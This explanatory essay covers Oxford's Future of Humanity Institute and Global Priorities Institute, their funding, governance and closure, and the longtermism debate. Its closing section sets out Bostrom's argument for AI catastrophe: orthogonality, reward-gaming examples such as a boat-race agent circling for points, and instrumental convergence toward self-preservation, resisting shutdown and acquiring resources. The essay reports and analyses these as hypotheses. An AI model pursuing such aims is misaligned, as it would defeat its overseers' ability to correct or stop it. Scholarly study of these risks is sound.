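# Oxford philosophy of AI risk after the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute

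## What were the two institutes, and how does Oxford house research of this kind?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the chance that it might destroy itself. GPI opened in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its first director, and its researchers studied how someone who wants to do as much good as possible should choose among causes. Both institutes helped turn human extinction, the far future and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence into subjects that philosophers and economists write about in academic journals. FHI closed in April 2024 and GPI at the end of July 2025.

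The term "existential risk" comes up throughout their work. It means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would qualify, but a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not if the survivors could rebuild.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Suppose a government can bury nuclear waste in cheap containers that will leak into drinking water in five hundred years, or in more expensive ones that won't. A longtermist gives the people who would drink that water the same weight as people alive today, and so thinks the choice matters a great deal.

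AI ethics is the study of how people should build, use and govern AI, including fairness, privacy, accountability and human autonomy. A typical question is whether the police should be allowed to scan a crowd with face-recognition software. The field overlaps with work on existential risk, since a machine that could kill everyone also raises ethical questions, but the two have mostly developed around different examples.

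### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began as a three-year project. In 2005 the technology author James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small portion went to Bostrom's institute, according to *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. On its first website, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects."

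The early budget was modest. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history written as the institute closed, Anders Sandberg (2024) reports that the Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Sandberg was a senior researcher there and warns that his account is not unbiased. Besides Bostrom, the institute had three salaried researchers, who took on work at the edge of their interests to bring in money. Their first large project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. Later the insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were endangering their whole industry by all relying on the same few catastrophe models. Up to 2016, about 60% of the institute's money came from the Martin School, and Amlin and private donors supplied about a fifth each.

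Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about machines far more capable than people, allowed the institute to grow. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for work on decisions under deep uncertainty. Elon Musk also gave money (Oxford Times, 2024). The foundation Open Philanthropy gave the most, granting £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Just before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff, with teams on biological risks and the governance of AI, a two-year programme for young researchers, and scholarships for doctoral students.

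Effective altruism explains a good part of this growth. It is both a research field and a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on what they find. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, developed much of its theory. Ord worked at FHI and MacAskill at GPI, and Open Philanthropy was close to the movement. So people in and around the movement supplied researchers, an audience and, eventually, most of the money.

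FHI's researchers looked for questions that seemed important and that few academics had studied. They tried to show that someone could make progress on a question, then hoped to hand it to a larger field. In 2007, for example, they held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's workings into a computer. A year later, Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it. Much of the daily work was conversation at a whiteboard among people from different disciplines.

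One of their papers gives a good idea of the style. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand looked at reassurances that particle accelerators would not produce something that could destroy the planet. Physicists had argued that the chance was minute. But an argument can contain a mistake, so the probability that matters has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

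Suppose, for illustration, that the physicists' argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments of this kind contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. Once a stated risk is much smaller than the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it, the figure is of very little use to a decision-maker. The three authors found the earlier safety analyses somewhat flawed and suggested how to make later ones more rigorous.

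### The Global Priorities Institute

FHI's researchers cared little for academic convention, whereas GPI set out to win over academics with papers in peer-reviewed journals, a working paper series and published research agendas. In a history on its website, GPI describes its subject as the unresolved questions that matter most to people who want to do the most good, "where good is understood in impartial terms." Impartial here means that a person's welfare counts the same regardless of their nationality or date of birth.

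Philosophers at the institute wrote about the value of future generations, how to act on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, and digital minds, meaning possible AI systems with experiences or interests that matter morally. Its economists and their outside collaborators worked on topics such as how to weigh the economic growth AI might bring against the existential risk it might pose. Its psychologists studied how ordinary people judge human extinction.

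GPI had no party line. Its publication list includes the best-known defence of a strong form of longtermism, by Greaves and MacAskill. It also includes several papers by David Thorstad, a philosopher on the institute's staff, who challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value and argued against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself.

The institute put much of its effort into supporting researchers as well as producing papers. It held 20 academic workshops, ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers, and trained economists before their doctorates, some of whom went on to Stanford, MIT and Chicago. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt credited Greaves with building a community of philosophers and economists where there had been none. Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed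 Greaves as director.

### Who employs the staff, and who decides

An Oxford institute can have its own name, director and website without employing anyone. A host faculty employs the institute's staff and approves its hiring, fundraising and spending. FHI's host was the Faculty of Philosophy, through which its researchers held their contracts with the university.

Oxford's faculties sit within academic divisions, which are under Council, the university's governing body. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), each division's board oversees budgets, staffing and fundraising in its subjects, while faculties and departments handle these matters day to day. The board of Oxford's Humanities Division says in *Governance* that its duties include approving faculties' requests to create posts or fill vacant ones, and approving the academic appointments that faculties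 make.

To hire someone to work on AI risk, an institute's director first persuades a foundation to pay. If the funder or the gift is new and significant, a central university committee reviews it, according to the student newspaper Cherwell. The money then goes into an account within the faculty. Even with millions of pounds from a foundation, the institute cannot hire anyone until the faculty agrees to the post and obtains any approval it needs from the division. A panel interviews the candidates. FHI's panels included academics from outside the institute, and Sandberg thinks their presence limited whom it could choose.

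The type of contract matters as much as the money. The University of Oxford's *Contract type*, a guide for departments, sets out the main options:

- A permanent contract requires that general university income pays for the post and that the work is essential to the department's future plans.
- An open-ended, externally funded contract requires a reasonable prospect that outside money will continue, and again that the work is central to the department's plans. Departments may not use this type for academic staff.
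- A fixed-term contract requires an objective reason. A standard example is a research project that depends on a time-limited grant, where nobody expects the work to continue after the money runs out.

Both of the more secure types depend on the department's own priorities. Even if an institute has a generous funder and many applicants, its researchers will have trouble getting anything better than a fixed-term contract if the host department does not regard their work as central. Fixed-term contracts also become harder to renew over time. After four years of continuous service, a further fixed-term contract without an objective reason may legally count as an indefinite one, so a department has to take particular care before offering it.

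FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to roughly 30% of them. He defends the practice on the grounds that dismissing someone at Oxford is close to impossible, so short contracts, he writes, let the institute take a chance on unusual people who might not work out. That seems right, but short contracts also made the institute's survival depend on its employer, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

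### Endowments and teaching departments

Universities can pay for philosophy with endowments as well as grants. An endowment is a gift that the university invests, so that the returns pay for posts or research indefinitely. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported on one endowed professorship, thought to be the oldest in philosophy at any university, that took a new name after a new donation 400 years after it was founded. Its holders have not needed to win a new grant every three years.

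Three other Oxford bodies also study AI, and their money and their place in the university differ from those of the two that closed.

| Body | Founded | Host | Main funding | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Faculty of Philosophy | Oxford Martin School at first, later Open Philanthropy | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | University of Oxford (no faculty listed in its own history) | No funders listed in its own history | Closed end of July 2025 |
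| Institute for Ethics in AI | Announced 2019, launched 2021 | Faculty of Philosophy | Gift from Stephen A. Schwarzman | Active |
| Uehiro Oxford Institute | 2024, replacing a centre that dated from 2003 | Humanities Division | Gift from the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education | Active |
| Oxford Internet Institute | 2001 | Itself a department, in the Social Sciences Division | Founding gift from Dame Stephanie Shirley, with matching public money | Active |

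The Faculty of Philosophy hosts the Institute for Ethics in AI, as it hosted FHI, so the faculty alone cannot account for their different outcomes. The institute's money came as part of a £150 million gift for the humanities from Schwarzman, the chairman of the investment firm Blackstone. Its posts also differed from FHI's. The faculty's announcement of the first staff, *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, lists a director, two postdoctoral fellows (one of them, Carina Prunkl, from FHI) and two associate professors. The associate professors, Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown, also became tutorial fellows of Oxford colleges, which involves teaching undergraduates. Because a faculty needs people to teach whether or not AI ethics stays in fashion, staff like these have a security that researchers on grants lack.

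The Uehiro Oxford Institute answers directly to the Humanities Division, whereas its predecessor, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and for years shared an office building with FHI. Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024) linked the move to the need for several disciplines to work together. FHI had the same need but stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg recalls that senior hires from other fields were nearly impossible. The Uehiro gift pays for senior appointments and graduate scholarships as well as postdoctoral fellowships, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024).

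Despite its name, the Oxford Internet Institute has been a full department since it opened, and it has offered its own graduate degrees since 2006, according to the institute's *Our History*. It offers master's courses and doctorates in the social science of the internet and in social data science, so it has teaching to do whatever happens to any one research grant.

A department also has a say in how the university is governed. The head of the Oxford Internet Institute sits by right on the board of the Social Sciences Division, alongside the heads of economics and law. The Humanities Division's board reserves places mainly for faculty chairs and deputies, and none for the director of an institute inside a faculty. If FHI disagreed with the Faculty of Philosophy about hiring, the faculty's own officers would ordinarily have put FHI's case to the board.

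## Does reducing the risk of extinction matter more than anything else?

Greaves and MacAskill gave the best-known argument that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than anything else, or very nearly, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, first circulated in 2019 and revised in 2021. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now, matter most in the most important decisions we face today.

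Greaves and MacAskill think that when a society or a philanthropist decides how to spend a large sum, any option close to the best overall will also be close to the best for the far future, and that most of the good such an option does will come after the next hundred years. This is a much stronger claim than the longtermism of the nuclear waste example, because someone can insist on the better containers and still think that a new children's hospital matters more.

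Extinction is relevant to strong longtermism, though the definition doesn't mention it, because it is permanent. Preventing it is one of the few things people can do now that would clearly still make a difference in ten thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill's argument also requires that the future be very large, that we can affect it, and that expected value is the right guide to action.

### The argument, premise by premise

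According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the astronomical scale of the far future. That scale depends mostly on how many individuals might live. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of this number: a main one of 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros), a low one of 10^18, and a deliberately restricted one of 10^14. The restricted figure comes from assuming that ten billion people live in each century and that humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species. The larger figures are probability-weighted averages over many possible futures, so even a small chance that people settle other star systems or live as digital minds raises them enormously.

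Numbers on this scale matter most if it is good to bring happy people into existence, which many philosophers deny. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some ways of affecting the far future, such as influencing which values a very powerful AI acts on, would change how well people live rather than how many there are. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* offers a more surprising reply. Take the view that only average welfare matters. If N individuals exist whatever we do, with average welfare a, then adding n people with welfare w changes the average by

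n(w − a) / (N + n)

When N is much bigger than n, this is roughly n(w − a)/N, so adding twice as many people does about twice as much good. Someone who cares only about average welfare therefore still has reason to add more people, as long as they are better off than the average. But the approximation needs a huge background population. The hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived are far too few, so N has to include animals and perhaps life elsewhere in the universe.

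Can we affect a future that large? Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, both then at FHI, worked through one case in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They supposed that $250 billion of spending would remove one hundredth of the risk that a biological catastrophe kills everyone this century. They valued the future at 10^16 years of life. At the low end of one of their three risk models, the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 in 20,000, so the spending saves

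1/20,000 × 1/100 × 10^16 = 5 billion years of life

at $50 each. Across all three models the price runs from about 12 cents to $1,600. They allowed that the same money would do much more about a smaller disaster, one that kills between 10,000 and 100,000 people once a century, and cut that risk by a fifth. Even so, a year of life then costs at least $250,000.

Greaves and MacAskill use this work to estimate lives saved per $100. They compare this with bed nets that protect children from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. For AI, they suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, that gives the figures below.

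| Expected future lives | $100 on preventing pandemics | $100 on AI safety | $100 on bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 200 million | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10^18 | 200 | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10^14 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate in the bottom row, work on pandemics does slightly less good than bed nets, and work on AI is the only far-future work that still does more. The whole table also rests on guesses about what money can do, since nobody has measured how much $1 billion reduces the risk from AI.

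The remaining premise concerns expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 10 lives, so it beats saving 5 people for certain. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), written at GPI, sets out the usual arguments for choosing this way. One is that over enough independent gambles, someone who maximises expected value will almost certainly do better than someone who follows any other rule. This argument is weak for gambles on human extinction, which nobody can repeat. The other starts from axioms about consistent preferences and proves that anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising the expectation of some measure of value. But the axioms don't specify the measure. They allow someone to value the second trillion lives much less than the first, whereas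 the table's figures depend on counting every life equally.

All this concerns which outcomes are better. To reach a conclusion about what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add the premise that when the stakes are this high, people ought to choose something close to the best option if doing so requires no great sacrifice and violates no one's rights. They say the argument is most likely to fail over its cost-effectiveness figures, its treatment of cluelessness, or the worry that expected value leads to fanaticism.

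### Cluelessness

Greaves had written about the second of these herself, in *Cluelessness* (2016). Someone who helps a stranger across the road holds up a few drivers. The delay changes when the drivers conceive children, and so which children are born, and one of those children might become a tyrant. Greaves thinks this sort of ignorance is harmless, because we have just as much reason to fear that *not* helping will produce a tyrant, and the two possibilities cancel out.

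The effects of donating bed nets are harder to judge. Saving children's lives affects population, economic growth and politics for generations. There are real arguments both that these effects are good over the long run and that they are bad, and there is no obvious way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. One way to model it is to represent a person's beliefs with a range of reasonable probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose reasonable estimates of a donation's long-run effect run from 10,000 lives saved to 5,000 lost, and the direct effect is to save two people. Adding those two lives doesn't settle whether the donation is a good idea, because the total effect is still strongly negative on some of the reasonable estimates.

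This objection to longtermism also applies to the bed nets. A donor can't avoid it by focusing on near-term projects, because they have unforeseen distant effects too. The better response is to look for projects that aim at distant effects which are unusually easy to foresee.

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* explains that the distant future is usually harder to predict because the number of possible worlds grows exponentially with time, and in a chaotic system small errors about the present become large errors about the future. Extinction is the obvious candidate for an exception, since it would rule out most of those possible worlds. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, extends the point to the quality of the future, arguing that several plausible near-term events would have lasting and predictable effects on it.

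Our efforts to reduce the risk might not help. Research meant to make AI safer, for example, might also make it arrive sooner. Persson and Savulescu raise a more general version of this worry against MacAskill in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), written partly at the Oxford Uehiro Centre. They agree with him that people sometimes benefit others for its own sake and rarely harm them for its own sake. But they argue that harming is easier than benefiting, so accidental effects and the side effects of people looking after themselves and their families are more likely to be bad than good. They also doubt that concern for the far future could become a permanent part of human values while people remain so partial to those close to them.

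Their argument seems strongest against general optimism about where history is heading. It has less force against a targeted project like tracking asteroids, which has few ways to do accidental harm. Work on AI falls in between, and cluelessness makes the figures in the table much less reliable there, because we can be far more confident that extinction would last than that a particular grant makes it less likely.

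### Tiny chances of enormous value

In 2013 Bostrom suggested that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he argued, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth vastly more than a billion lives. The multiplication is easy to check:

10^52 × 1/100 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

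(Bostrom's own wording gives a smaller total, 10^20, but both are absurdly large.) Tarsney points out that, by this reasoning, we should give up enormous and fairly certain benefits to people alive today for a practically zero chance of success. In a version of this problem called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

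Longtermists often answer that the risks they care about are not nearly this improbable. By many estimates, extinction this century is more likely than the dangers people wear seat belts against. That's true of the risks, but a donor has to consider how much a donation reduces them. On the figures above, $100 for pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of extinction by about 2 in 10^16. A single vote in a national election also has only a small chance of changing the result, but few people conclude that nobody should vote. The comparison helps most when many people act together, as a government does, because their combined effort is much more likely to make a difference.

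In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that we could ignore very small probabilities. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI, and Teruji Thomas of GPI, shows why this is difficult. In their example, you have a guaranteed good outcome and can trade it for a 99.9% chance of one that is a thousand times better. That looks like a good deal, and so does each further trade on the same terms. But after 23,000 trades you have about a one-in-ten-billion chance of something unimaginably good, and nothing otherwise. Accepting that result is reckless. Refusing one of the trades looks timid, because you pass up an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. The remaining option is to accept every trade but still say that the last gamble is worse than the original outcome, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than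 B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Nobody has a theory that avoids all three problems, so the fact that longtermism can lead to reckless choices counts against it less than it first seems to.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes replacing expected value with a more modest rule that rejects only stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a better one. Only someone who prefers worse outcomes would choose the dominated option. But the rule usually doesn't settle which option to choose. For example, a 1% chance of saving a thousand people has ten times the expected value of saving one person for certain. The gamble gives a better chance of saving a thousand people but a worse chance of saving at least one, so neither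 option dominates.

Tarsney points out that people who care about the total value in the world are already very uncertain about what that total is. Suppose they are so uncertain that one extra life raises the chance of reaching any particular total by a tiny amount, β. Saving one person for certain then raises that chance by β, while the gamble raises it by about 1% × 1,000 × β, or 10β. If that holds for every total, the gamble now dominates, and the modest rule gives the same answer as expected value.

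The agreement doesn't hold for long shots. A gamble with probability p of success can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than p, however big the prize. If p is smaller than β, the certain option does better at that total, so the gamble doesn't dominate. Under this rule, then, people should take ordinary good bets but may turn down the mugger. This would support longtermists in cases where the chance of making a difference is reasonably large. In other cases, reducing extinction risk would be permissible but not required. How large the chance must be depends on how uncertain we should be about the total value of the universe, which is also hard to determine.

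### The epistemic challenge

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) considers whether, as we look further ahead, our ability to make a predictable difference might shrink faster than the value at stake grows. He compares spending money on reducing existential risk with spending it on helping people now. In his model, each year brings some chance of an event that makes the earlier reduction in risk irrelevant, so its expected benefits shrink over time. For example, if we prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, but an asteroid kills everyone three hundred years later, preventing the pandemic makes no difference after that.

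If the chance of such an event is n per year, the difference lasts 1/n years on average. Let p be the probability that the money prevents extinction and u the value of a year of civilisation. In a world that stays about the same size, the expected benefit is roughly

p × u / n

If n is one in a thousand, the astronomical future shrinks to a thousand years. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed, so its value grows with the cube of time. The benefit is then proportional to 1/n^4, so halving n multiplies the benefit by sixteen instead of two.

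He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we are happy to maximise expected value, since even a small probability of the expanding civilisation is enough to support it. But on some serious views about how the world works, nearly all the expected value comes from that small probability. If you think large-scale space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would make the future a billion times more valuable, the other 999 chances hardly affect your decision. Those who find that acceptable have an answer to the epistemic challenge, but others will need to argue that a very large future is reasonably likely.

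### High risk, low reward

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high have *less* reason to expect astronomical benefits from reducing it. He grants that extinction is bad, that the future counts fully and that we should maximise expected value, and his objection does not depend on scepticism about prediction.

Suppose each century of human civilisation has value v, and each century carries the same risk r that everyone dies before any of that value arrives. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up the value of every century gives

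v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r = 0.2, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and the whole future is worth 4v. That level of risk is close to what several Oxford researchers believe. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything that follows. The gain is

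f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. A cut of one tenth is worth 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century, whether r is 20% or 2%. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely gains only v, which is a great deal by ordinary standards but not astronomical.

If we measure the reduction in percentage points instead, the work is less valuable when the risk is higher. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.5v when the risk is 2% per century and 0.05v when it is 20%. The gain is smaller at 20% because humanity, if it survives one century, faces the same high risk in the next.

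*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, describes a related effect on people's behavior. In its model, each generation cares about its descendants. Parents can make up for their own mortality by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction, so a higher risk of extinction leads people to discount the future more heavily and weakens their incentive to prevent it. Thorstad's argument is about the value of reducing the risk, while this one is about people's willingness to do so. The paper proposes binding international agreements as a remedy.

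The assumption that every century has the same value is easy to question, since a civilisation that spreads to other planets would presumably be worth more each century. Thorstad considers this too, but growth helps less than one might expect. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the gain rises from 0.1v to 0.5v if value grows in proportion to time, to 4.5v if it grows with the square of time, and to 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as in Tarsney's expanding civilisation. Steady growth of at least 25% per century would make the gain unlimited, because it is enough to offset a 20% risk, but the speed of light eventually rules out such growth for anything that depends on physical space. Without growth, reducing the risk by a tenth in *every* century would gain about 0.56v, if someone knew how to do that.

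### The time of perils

The argument depends most on the assumption that risk stays constant, which many longtermists reject. They think we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a short period in which humanity has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If we get through, they expect the risk to fall and stay low.

Suppose the risk of extinction falls to 0.1% per century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% still adds 0.02 to the chance of survival, so the gain is 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v. That is two hundred times the gain in the constant-risk model, and all of the increase comes from the lower risk assumed for later centuries.

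The value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts and how safe the world is afterwards. The table applies the same 10% cut in this century's risk to several combinations of the two, with a risk of 20% per century until the perilous period ends.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
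| 10 centuries | 0.36v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.13v | 0.39v | 3.0v |

If the danger lasts for two thousand years, the result is almost the same as in the simple model, because humanity will probably die out before it reaches safety. So a longtermist who thinks the risk is high today must also believe that it will soon fall to an extremely low level.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect this and finds them unconvincing. One is that richer societies spend more on safety, much as they eventually clean up their air. But in economic models with this result, danger tends to be a by-product of how much people produce and consume, whereas the risks from engineered viruses and advanced AI come from new technology, which richer societies keep inventing. Another reason is that humanity will spread to other planets. That would help against asteroids, though not obviously against a hostile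 AI that could follow us there, and it would need to happen soon. A third is that humanity will become wiser, but there is little evidence for this.

A superintelligent system that shared human values might also permanently reduce the other risks, in which case the next century or so would be decisive. This seems to me the most promising route to a short time of perils, but it depends on strong claims about what such systems could do and on whether they would stay under control. This possibility also makes the timing of superintelligence important. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from the strong longtermist case and examines whether it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive in the near or the far future, since existential risk from every source accumulates while we wait.

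Some forecasts of the perils are less alarming. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the idea of a time of perils to assess whether scientific progress is still worthwhile if it makes biological disasters more likely. In its preferred model, the harms of science cancel out its benefits if the perils raise mortality by 0.12%. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply an increase of between 0.002% and 0.04%. These figures concern deaths rather than extinction, so they can't supply a value for r. They do suggest that anyone who assumes a very dangerous century needs to justify that assumption. In Thorstad's model, a lower risk makes the future longer and each percentage point of safety more valuable.

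If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, and each century has ten billion lives, getting through this one is worth 50 billion lives rather than Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24. In their table, $100 spent on pandemics would then save about 0.00001 lives, and bed nets would be 2,500 times better. But $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.05 lives, twice as many as bed nets, if we keep the assumption that $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes. Someone who thinks the total risk is 20% would probably also put the risk from AI well above 0.1%, which would raise the figure further. Without the astronomical numbers, Thorstad's model no longer supports the claim that the far future outweighs everything else. Whether AI safety is still a better buy than bed nets then depends on how much the money reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

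### The debate since 2025

Greaves, Thorstad and Jacob Barrett edited *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. It includes *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and Thorstad is among that paper's most persistent critics. Much of the disagreement is now about how many decisions the view applies to. A chapter by Greaves and Tarsney distinguishes two versions. On the minimal version, there are a few unusually good opportunities to protect the far future, and the argument applies to people deciding whether to fund them. On the expansive version, the far future determines what is best in nearly every choice, and would still do so even if the world spent far more on protecting it. The familiar arguments about extinction support the minimal version much better than the expansive one.

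Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue in the same volume that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If eight billion people are alive, cutting the chance that they all die by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million of them in expectation. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, like those governments already use for road safety, would justify a lot of spending on those grounds alone. This argument doesn't depend on a time of perils, because it counts only people who are already alive. But it can't show that preventing extinction matters more than anything else, because other policies can do as much good as saving eight million lives.

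MacAskill now argues in *Better Futures* that improving the future is of comparable priority to making sure there is one. He uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation achieves a tenth of the value it could have. Removing every risk of extinction would raise the expected value by a quarter, while getting from a tenth to two tenths would double it. These figures are only illustrative, and improving the values of a distant civilisation may be much harder than preventing a pandemic. Still, someone can accept every premise of strong longtermism and spend their career on something other than preventing extinction.

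AI has a special place in almost every version of the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that longtermists who say which existential risk is greatest this century often name AI, so doubts about the arguments for AI risk are also doubts about how much longtermism requires of us. If those arguments fail, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. Greaves and MacAskill's figures support this, since on their restricted estimate of the future only the spending on AI does more good than the bed nets.

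## Why did Oxford philosophers think advanced AI could be catastrophic?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. It is broader than existential risk because it includes harms from which humanity could recover. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety assume some chance, even if only 0.1%, that AI causes a catastrophe. The best-known argument for taking that chance seriously is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

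A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is a mind that far outperforms the best humans at almost every kind of thinking. His argument that one might be dangerous has three main premises:

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. For most goals, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help the machine succeed.
3. A machine much more capable than people could prevail over anyone who tried to stop it.

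If these claims are true, a company that gives such a machine slightly the wrong goal may not get a chance to correct the mistake. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to dislike people.

### Can a very intelligent machine have any goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom named the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. A good planner can plan a hospital or a bank robbery, and in the same way someone could in principle build a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom thinks a goal like that would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for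 complicated goals, and a machine with a strong desire to become less intelligent probably won't remain highly intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be clever enough to outwit us without realising that counting sand is pointless. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but it wouldn't stop him from being brilliant at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly without fully understanding them. According to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom's book also relies on the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelmingly strong.

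Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at planning. But they think a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes reflecting on its own goals. They think such a machine wouldn't keep an arbitrary goal. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. If humans can combine general intelligence with dangerous goals, it is hard to see why machines couldn't.

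The thesis is only about what is possible, though. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, written at FHI, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could physically exist. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that our safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, which their designers and training data will constrain. For example, a company selling an assistant has no reason to give it the goal of counting grains of sand.

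This is a good objection to relying on orthogonality alone, and the best reply comes from experience with training. In reinforcement learning, a designer rewards a system for doing well, and the system gradually changes to earn more reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The designer may reward the wrong thing, as happened with a system that was supposed to win a boat race but instead steered in circles collecting points. Or the reward may be right and the system may still learn the wrong goal. One system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them in a world without monsters. These failures are harmless, but they show that designers don't always get the goals they intend, which is enough for the argument's first premise.

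### Why would it seek resources and resist shutdown?

A machine whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or buy more computers, and it couldn't prove anything after someone switched it off. Bostrom's more general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources.

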